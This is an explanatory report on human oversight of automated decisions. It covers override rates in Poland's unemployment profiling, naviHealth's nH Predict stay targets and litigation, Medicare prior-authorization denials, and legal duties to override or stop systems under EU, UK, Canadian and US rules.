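Lack of time was the main reason, according to AlgorithmWatch, and staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The first reason is plausible because the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, and one short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. A counsellor who spent five minutes writing a justification could have done another interview in that time.

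As with the Home Office's IPIC software, staff had to explain a decision only when they disagreed with the system. Polish counsellors also saw a warning, and a ministry could inspect every change they made.

Counsellors also influenced the result by translating what people said into fixed answers, which those people could not see. The 0.58% does not include this influence. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score. Others might have used the same freedom to get someone into profile II.

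Like the Australian assessors who can edit answers but cannot override a funding level, these counsellors had some practical control that the official count did not include. This control was harder to check than an override because the file recorded only the ticked answer and the resulting profile.

AlgorithmWatch reports that many job centres treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment. The national average of 0.58% could therefore reflect a mix of offices where staff never changed a profile and a few where they did so regularly.

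### Auditors, judges and the end of profiling

Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the job centres and found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, according to AlgorithmWatch. The scoring rules treated women differently from men. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in profile III, which offered the least help. Staff changed one profile in 172, too few to offset these disparities.

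Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal. On 6 June 2018, the court struck down a provision on profiling and gave the government 12 months to replace it, as summarised in the Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018). The main defect was that a ministerial regulation, rather than an Act of Parliament, determined which personal data the system could use. The judges also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile.

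In another decision the same day (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018), the judges drew parliament's attention to gaps in the law that they could not rule on in the case. One was that the law did not state whether the computer's result was binding or whether staff could correct it. Only the software and the handbook provided for this override. The judges wrote that a statute had to settle the question, because a fully automated decision would require extra safeguards, such as the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

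They found a similar gap in the rules on changing a profile later. A job centre could reassess someone whose circumstances had changed, but the regulation left it unclear whether the person could ask for this. Refusing to take part in profiling meant removal from the unemployment register.

The Polish government abandoned profiling instead of repairing it. In May 2019 the president signed an amendment that let job centres offer any form of help without setting a profile, according to gov.pl's *Faster help from the employment office* (2019). *Profiling help for an unemployed person* dates the end of profiling to June 2019. Job centres could easily work without it because counsellors were already interviewing people and arranging help, but the shortage of staff and money remained.

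The official notice also cites a 2016 survey of 327 job centres. Staff at 44.6% of them said profiling had not helped them assist people better, and staff at another 21.4% found its usefulness hard to judge. The remaining third or so presumably found it helpful. AlgorithmWatch says the first group called profiling useless, which is stronger than the official wording.

### What an override rate can show

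A low override rate may mean that the results are accurate. But staff may also defer to the software even when their own evidence contradicts it, have no time to look for errors, or expect blame if they depart from the result. An employer can add to the pressure by setting targets for following predictions, as critics allege UnitedHealth did in its nursing-home coverage decisions. Where the law forbids overrides, as it does for home care funding levels in Australia, the rate is zero regardless of how good the results are.

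High override rates are just as ambiguous. If screeners reject a third of the mandatory labels, the threshold may be too low, or the screeners may be ignoring good predictions.

In an invented example, two offices each handle 1,000 cases, and the software gets 100 wrong at each office. Each office's staff override 50 results, a rate of 5%. Overriding a wrong result always corrects it, and overriding a right one always makes it wrong.

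| | Staff override | Staff accept |
|---|---|---|
| Result is wrong | Office A: 40; Office B: 5 | Office A: 60; Office B: 95 |
| Result is right | Office A: 10; Office B: 45 | Office A: 890; Office B: 855 |

Office A ends up with 70 wrong decisions, the 60 errors its staff accepted plus the 10 they introduced. Office B ends up with 140, more than the 100 it would have had with no overrides. Its staff are no better than chance at choosing which results to override, since they override 5% of both the wrong results and the right ones.

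Allegheny looks more like Office A, because screeners rejected a larger share of the false labels than of the correct ones. Nobody can fill in this table for Poland, because there is no count of wrong profiles and a wrong profile is hard to define. The ministry originally tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It had not estimated anyone's chances of finding a job, so there was no prediction to compare with what happened later.

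Even so, a very low override rate limits how many errors the overrides can have corrected. If one Polish profile in 20 was wrong, changing 0.58% of profiles could have corrected at most 12% of the errors. If only one in 500 was wrong, the same rate could have corrected them all. As with the Australian home care tool, only a blind reassessment of randomly chosen cases could show which error rate is closer to the truth.

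### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a screener closes a dangerous case that received a low score. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a screener sends an investigator to a family because of a false label.

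Much of the older evidence on over-reliance on automated systems comes from pilots in highly automated cockpits and from medical diagnosis. In the experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure could make people rely too heavily on the system, while holding them accountable for their decisions reduced this. Polish counsellors also worked under time pressure, but they had to justify a decision only when they disagreed with the system, so accountability encouraged them to agree with it.

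Other experiments found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. People who see a system make mistakes may stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are, though they are more willing to keep using it if they have some control over its output. Researchers have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasting. They have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where a correct answer already exists, such as finding a fault in a machine, so the cockpit results may not apply directly to staff who are judging what will happen to a child.

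*Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that compared investigation decisions made with and without access to an algorithm. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores. The estimates are imprecise, but taken at face value they suggest that these disparities may have disappeared.

This result and the finding that Allegheny staff reduced the tool's disparities can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. The experiment compares staff who have a tool with staff who don't, while Stapleton and colleagues compare staff who have a tool with the tool alone. Staff and software could each correct some of the other's mistakes. The experiment also relies on the algorithm to identify low-risk children. If some families have longer records because agencies watched them more closely, as critics of the Allegheny tool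 argue, the score may reflect that scrutiny.

Comparing staff with and without a tool can't show how they respond to a particular wrong score, and experiments on individual judgement don't explain everything that happens in an office. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how well staff oversaw the software. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of people's thinking. If this finding is right, training Polish counsellors to be more sceptical would have achieved little while they had five minutes per person and had to defend every change.

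An agency could test its own staff without putting anyone at risk by giving 40 screeners the same 30 closed cases, with correct scores for half the screeners and altered scores for the others. If the altered scores changed many decisions, the screeners were relying on the score more than on the file. But staff may behave differently when they know that no child is in danger, as De-Arteaga and colleagues warn about laboratory studies in general.

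## Nursing-home coverage predictions at UnitedHealth

Managers can discourage staff from overruling software without taking away their power to do so. Former employees say this happened at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. Its case managers used nH Predict, a statistical tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. They could ask for a longer stay than the tool predicted, but naviHealth tracked how closely their patients' stays matched the predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool determines coverage.

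### How the insurer decides when to stop paying

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and older. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage. By 2023 more than 30 million people, over half of those eligible, had joined Medicare Advantage, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more if it spends less on care. The insurer must still cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers.

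Someone recovering from a stroke or a broken hip may need weeks of nursing and therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility for patients who have spent three days in hospital and still need skilled care. In 2022, the average stay under traditional Medicare cost about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care visits at home. A Medicare Advantage insurer usually decides whether to pay for a stay before the patient is admitted, a step called prior authorization, and later decides when to stop paying.

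The predictions mainly concern the decision to stop paying. Ross and Herman (2023) describe the process in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news site STAT. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help they need to use the toilet. The software compares these details with a database of 6 million past patients and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. As that date approaches, the case manager gathers the medical records and either asks for more time or recommends ending payment. A naviHealth physician makes the final decision.

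The tool predicted a 17-day nursing-home stay for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. Such predictions are based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that some people leave because they can't afford to remain, and the software learns from their stays too. Even an accurate average is too short for many patients. The company could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

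### Four hours per patient

In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days, according to internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman. In 2023 it lowered the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so ten people with 100 predicted days between them could stay for just under 101 days in total.

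If a case manager has 27 patients and the tool predicts 17 days for each, the predicted total is 459 days. The 3% target allows the whole group 13.8 extra days. The 1% target allows 4.6 days, or about four hours per patient. If one patient catches pneumonia and needs ten more days, the other 26 have to leave a combined 5.4 days early for the group to meet the 1% target.

Even if the predictions were right on average, a case manager would often miss the target by chance. If individual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of six days, the total for 27 patients has a standard deviation of about 31 days (six times the square root of 27). The case manager would then miss the 1% target about 44% of the time and the 3% target about 33% of the time, even if no patient stayed longer than necessary. These variations even out over thousands of patients, so a whole company can meet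 the same target much more easily than one employee can.

The 2023 target included "short stays", in which patients quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them, so the two targets may not be directly comparable. Counting short stays gives case managers more room to let other patients stay longer, but it is troubling that some of this room comes from patients going back to hospital. If a patient predicted to stay 17 days returns to hospital on day five, that offsets 12 extra days for someone else.

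A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute the 1% target, but said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson also said that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed the target, and did not apply it to individual patients. Former case managers disagreed. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said managers held her personally to the 3% target and then to the 1% target. The company fired her in 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this one. The target's existence is therefore well supported, but the evidence of its effect on patients comes largely from former employees, most of them anonymous.

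The physicians' review was supposed to protect patients from a wrong prediction. In 2021, case managers complained internally that a physician was rejecting their requests to extend care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it trained its physicians to read all the documents and apply Medicare's rules. If some did not, the case managers' requests had little effect, and a physician's signature was weak evidence of an independent decision.

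Managers could also loosen the controls quickly and without new software. UnitedHealth had internal rules that steered some rehabilitation requests, including those for people with cognitive impairment, towards a quick denial. In early November 2023, managers told reviewers to stop following the rules and use more discretion, according to TipRanks' *UnitedHealth said to use secret rules to restrict rehab care, STAT reports*.

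### Denial rates in the Senate investigation

The Senate subcommittee began investigating Medicare Advantage insurers in May 2023. Its majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS, and published their report in October 2024. They found that UnitedHealthcare had refused a growing share of requests for care after a hospital stay:

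| Year | All three types of facility | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Regulators collected only this combined rate, so they could not have seen the increase shown in the table.

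These rates count initial refusals to pay for admission, whereas the targets concerned patients who had already been admitted. They are therefore weak evidence of how often UnitedHealth cut stays short. They also don't show that nH Predict caused the refusals. Nursing-home denials rose most in 2022, naviHealth's first full year of managing this care for UnitedHealthcare, but the increase began earlier. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing homes fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022.

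In a lawsuit over nH Predict, UnitedHealth submitted a sworn declaration that naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Multiplying the Senate's denial rates by the number of requests gives about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, roughly 40% of them for those two kinds of hospital. If the declaration is right, nH Predict cannot explain that part of the increase.

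The investigators found signs that software affected decisions. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. In tests of a different model, which sorted requests for automatic approval or human review, staff worked faster and denied more requests. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, so some may have been correct.

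The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the data troubling whether the denials were "the result of predictive technology or human discretion", and did not claim to have determined which was the cause.

### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth. They allege the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. They want to represent other affected patients in a class action.

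Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal Medicare law barred several of the plaintiffs' claims. He let them continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. These claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, so the plaintiffs could win without showing that the predictions were inaccurate.

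UnitedHealth tried to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 it ordered much wider disclosure:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, what it was for and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
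| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who recommend care after hospital | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Projected savings on this care from buying naviHealth | General revenue and profit figures |
| Oversight | Related government investigations, and its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The staff evaluations could show how managers used the 1% target, but the public may not see them because the court has already dealt with requests to seal documents in the case.

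UnitedHealth objected that two of the plaintiffs' requests for information about nH Predict's development rested on a "faulty premise" about its use. The company maintains that the tool does not make coverage decisions, and had earlier described it as a guide that helps families and care providers understand what a patient may need. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left this dispute for later. Even if UnitedHealth is right that a physician formally makes every denial, the prediction could still determine when the review happens and which result staff feel pressured to reach. A court interpreting the contract will have to decide how much independent judgement a decision by "physicians" requires.

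In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would undermine a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth filed a new answer to the complaint on 4 September. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no decision on class certification or on whether UnitedHealth broke the contract.

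### Why successful appeals leave most denials in place

In 2022 Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied about 3.4 million of more than 46 million prior authorization requests, according to the Senate report. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of the denials, and the insurers overturned the vast majority of those.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 of those appeals succeed. The other 920 denials stand, and 900 would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

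As with Michigan's fraud findings, the success rate on appeal doesn't apply to the denials nobody challenged. An appeal may also succeed because a doctor sends records that were missing the first time. The health department's inspector general offers a better estimate of how many denials are wrong. Its staff examined a sample from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's rules. At that rate, 130 of the 1,000 denials would be wrong, and the 80 successful appeals would leave at least 50 of them uncorrected.

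An insurer could use appeals to find the cause of its mistakes and correct similar decisions for people who never complained. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. An employee said the aim was to make the correct decision early. The Senate investigators suspected that the company would concentrate on denials it expected patients to challenge and leave other denials unchanged.

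Patients already in a nursing home also have to decide whether to stay while they appeal, without knowing who will pay. In August 2020 UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of Dolores Millam, who had a broken leg and needed a mechanical lift to move. Ross and Herman report that nH Predict had predicted a stay of 15 days. Millam lost two appeals but stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000. In November a judge ordered full coverage after finding that she had still been a safety risk when payment ended. The ruling shows that the denial was wrong, but not that nH Predict caused it.

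Winning an appeal doesn't prevent another denial. Gloria Bent, who also testified under oath before the Senate subcommittee, said she successfully appealed two attempts to end payment for her husband's care after brain surgery. A third came a few days after her second win, and she lost that appeal. He went home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis. naviHealth declined to discuss his care without a privacy waiver.

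Appeals could also count against the case managers who might have prevented them. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, and former case managers said supervisors wanted to know why the patient had not been ready to leave.

Members of private Medicare plans file 93% of appeals over skilled nursing coverage, although they make up only about half of people on Medicare, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*.

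### The rule on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity by the individual patient's circumstances and have barred them from relying on software that ignores those circumstances. CMS, the agency that oversees Medicare, told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay but can't end payment based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

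A judge applied the same principle long before the rule, holding in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy and that blanket rules could not replace it.

It is hard to prove that a clinician who has seen the prediction would have reached the same decision without it. The Senate report criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing the assessment. One test would be to compare the dates payment ended with the predicted dates. If they matched closely even for patients whose notes recorded new infections or falls, the prediction was probably driving the decisions. An accurate tool would also produce some matches, so physicians would still need to read a sample of files without seeing the predictions.

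In 2015, CMS cited 56% of the insurer contracts it audited for clinically inappropriate denials. Those audits and the inspector general's 2019 sample predate the new rule, so they don't show whether insurers comply with it. For 2024, CMS planned to audit insurers covering about 88% of Medicare Advantage members and have physicians review denied requests. The Senate investigators doubted that these audits would examine enough cases to deter wrongful denials. The inspector general has since published two more reports with "troubling findings" about the scale of denials, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

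Insurers have also had to publish prior authorization figures since 31 March 2026. A single rate for all services would not have revealed UnitedHealthcare's earlier increase in denials, so the figures will be most useful if they separate nursing-home care from other services.

### Contractors' AI in traditional Medicare

In January 2026 CMS extended AI-assisted prior authorization to parts of traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot applies to services that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. It does not cover nursing-home stays.

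Only a licensed clinician with relevant expertise, and not the contractor's software, can decide not to approve a request, and CMS will audit the contractors, according to Kaizen Automation, an automation vendor. But the clinician works for the contractor, and Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* explains that the contractor earns a percentage of the savings when a request it reviewed doesn't lead to a paid claim. If that share were 10%, preventing a $10,000 procedure would earn the contractor $1,000. Some of those procedures may be unnecessary, which is why CMS started the pilot, but the contractor has a financial reason to refuse necessary ones too.

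Early results from Texas suggest that human review changes outcomes. Contractors initially approved about 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing a Washington Post report. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that failed at first. They may have corrected a strict initial screen, or the requesting doctors may have supplied missing documents. The Texas figures come from one state over a short period. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%, but they cover a different mix of services.

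Data from 16 hospitals in Washington indicate that the extra review lengthens waits, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Cantwell, which opposes the pilot. Some delays came from administrative faults. RISE's *New report* describes faulty portals and approval numbers that arrived late or that Medicare's payment contractors did not accept. In June 2026 the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) asked CMS for each state's processing times, approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeal rates, which would be much more complete than the Texas percentages.

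Appealing a refusal is harder under WISeR than in Medicare Advantage, where a patient can challenge it before treatment. The WISeR provider must first perform the service and submit a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A doctor unwilling to risk going unpaid can resubmit the request with more evidence but cannot appeal the refusal.

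## Legal duties to intervene in and stop a system

Many legal duties are meant to keep people in control of automated decisions, such as the duty of Medicare insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. Most of these duties require that someone be able to review, reject or contest an individual result. Lawmakers have paid less attention to who must stop a faulty system and what must happen before it restarts.

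| Rules | Include purely rule-based software? | Scope change | Override | Escalation or review | Pause or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | No | New conformity check after a substantial modification | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a result | Organisations must report risks to the provider and the regulator | Overseers must be able to halt the system, and organisations must suspend a risky one |
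| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | No specific duty | Human intervention on request | The person can contest the decision | No specific duty |
| UK rules of 2025 | Yes | No specific duty | Human intervention on request | The person can contest the decision | No specific duty |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Agencies update their impact assessment | A human makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Agencies tell people how to challenge a decision | Contingency plans at the two highest levels |
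| US memorandum M-25-21, for high-impact AI | No | Agencies reassess after a significant modification | Human oversight and intervention "suitable" for the use | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Agencies discontinue uses that do not meet minimum practices |

The EU Act and the American memorandum exclude software that only follows rules people have written. They would therefore not cover Michigan's fraud findings, Universal Credit's earnings calculation, the Polish profiles or the Australian payment cancellations, although fixed rules like these caused much of the harm in earlier cases. The Allegheny tool and nH Predict would meet both definitions of AI because they use statistical prediction. But the American memorandum binds only federal agencies, not a county or a private insurer.

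### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets design requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for deciding who qualifies for public benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse a result. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Perez).

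Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. A ban on overrides like the one in Australian home care would be hard to reconcile with these two articles.

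Under the Act, a stopped system should come to a halt "in a safe state". An industrial machine is usually safe when it stands still, but stopping a payment system leaves people without money. Perez points out that lawmakers rarely specify what counts as a safe state. In 2023, the federal agency CMS in effect defined one for Medicaid by letting states extend people's coverage while the states corrected their software.

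The EU planned to apply the high-risk duties from August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions. Until then, there will be no enforcement record showing whether the stop button works in a benefits office.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

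The word "solely" lets an organisation add a person at the end of the process and claim that Article 22 no longer applies. *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, warns that companies need only set up a human review department to avoid the GDPR's protections. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) noted that fully and partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination, since a reviewer may lack the time, context or skills to do more than approve the result.

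The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had little protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain how the agency had calculated the score.

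Under this ruling, a court looks at how much staff rely on a score, regardless of who formally makes the decision. Override rates like those from Poland and Allegheny could be evidence of that reliance. But a low rate has several possible explanations, so a court would also need to know how staff reached their decisions.

The United Kingdom has moved the other way since leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally permit automated decisions, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

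This definition should help someone who complains that officers merely click through recommendations, as Privacy International does about the Home Office's IPIC software. But if the complaint succeeds, the department may often be able to add the safeguards and keep automating the decisions. The safeguards also depend on the person knowing that a decision was made about them, which is unlikely when software only sets their position in a queue.

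### Canada's directive and Australia's missing framework

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, applies to software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Before using a system, a federal agency must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, and the agency needs a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable. The agency could also use this plan when deliberately pausing the system, if it has kept enough trained staff.

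A person who makes the final decision may not make it independently, as the complaints about physician review at naviHealth suggest. To check this, the public would need to know who can override a system and how often they do.

Canada's new public register of government AI systems lets people find out that a system exists but not how to challenge it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems that the government listed in November 2025. The entries describe each system's purpose, capabilities, data sources and developer, but the paper found that the register systematically obscures the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run the systems. Agencies use 86% of them internally for efficiency, so many may never decide anything about a member of the public.

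Australia has no general law of this kind yet, because the government only began work in July 2026 on the framework that the Robodebt inquiry recommended. For now, agencies rely on provisions in individual Acts, such as the one that covers automated decisions on job seekers' payments. These provisions allow agencies to automate decisions but do not require them to keep a way to stop the system.

### The American deadline to comply or stop

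The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management policy for US federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI:

1. Test the AI before using it.
2. Assess its likely effects, have an uninvolved person in the agency review the assessment, and get a signature from whoever accepts the risk.
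3. Monitor its performance and look for harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Under the memorandum, an agency must safely discontinue any use that does not comply. The memorandum is an unusually good test of whether a legal duty leads agencies to stop anything, because it sets specific tasks, a deadline and a consequence. But it creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant tool cannot enforce it.

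AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that software for deciding eligibility for benefits, detecting fraud and setting penalties is high-impact. An agency can keep using high-impact AI without following some or all of the seven practices if it documents that the output isn't really a principal basis for the decision, runs the tool as a limited pilot, or has its chief AI officer waive a requirement. A waiver is valid only if complying would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

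Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). Around the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the required practices for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
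| Labor | One high-impact use; said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring plans and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; its remaining deployed use did not yet meet every requirement |
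| Energy | Relabelled two uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | No updated inventory |

The deadline led agencies to withdraw some tools. Veterans Affairs withdrew four of the 94 it had in use. But most of the evidence of compliance is what agencies themselves entered in a form, and NASA's entries include a reassuring statement that doesn't match the details.

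Agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. OMB had granted year-long extensions for 206 uses under the previous administration's version, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*.

### Changing the label instead of the system

Some relabelling was probably justified. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot office assistant and a tool for building custom versions of it. Neither normally decides anyone's rights. But relabelling takes less ongoing work than keeping a waiver, and FedScoop found almost no waivers in use. One of the few was Energy's, for a document search tool it did not class as high-impact. So a low number of waivers is poor evidence that agencies are following the rules.

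The Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. At Homeland Security's rate, the health department would have labelled more than 100. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 89 of the department's uses as supporting health and medical services. Many of these may only help staff with routine work, but the department did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it had classified them.

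The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has given agencies another reason to remove the high-impact label. In August 2026 it advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, because an official's independent review generally means the output isn't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Under OMB's memorandum, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The two positions are compatible if the official reaches an independent view. But if the official usually follows the AI's output, the agency avoids testing and monitoring a tool that still largely determines who gets hired.

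Auditors have found documentation gaps even where agencies kept the "high-impact" label. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined five high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments written under older guidance. Four of the five had no records of data quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data.

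The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. TIGTA made two recommendations, on assessments and data quality procedures, but didn't recommend switching the tools off in the meantime. A missing assessment doesn't prove that a tool selects the wrong taxpayers, and stopping the tools would also have had drawbacks. But the memorandum's sanction for missing a requirement is to discontinue the use, and the IRS got more time instead.

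Other agencies had trouble with the even simpler duty of publishing an AI inventory. The Small Business Administration published its first in March 2026, although work on the reporting requirements began in 2020. Its officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they could not determine why the agency had not published earlier inventories, because records were missing and staff had left.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

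Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two faults. The policies expect people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. The policies also legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to its human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm works, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

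Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both for public review before adoption. This would put the burden of proof on agencies. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers are currently making human review their default safeguard.

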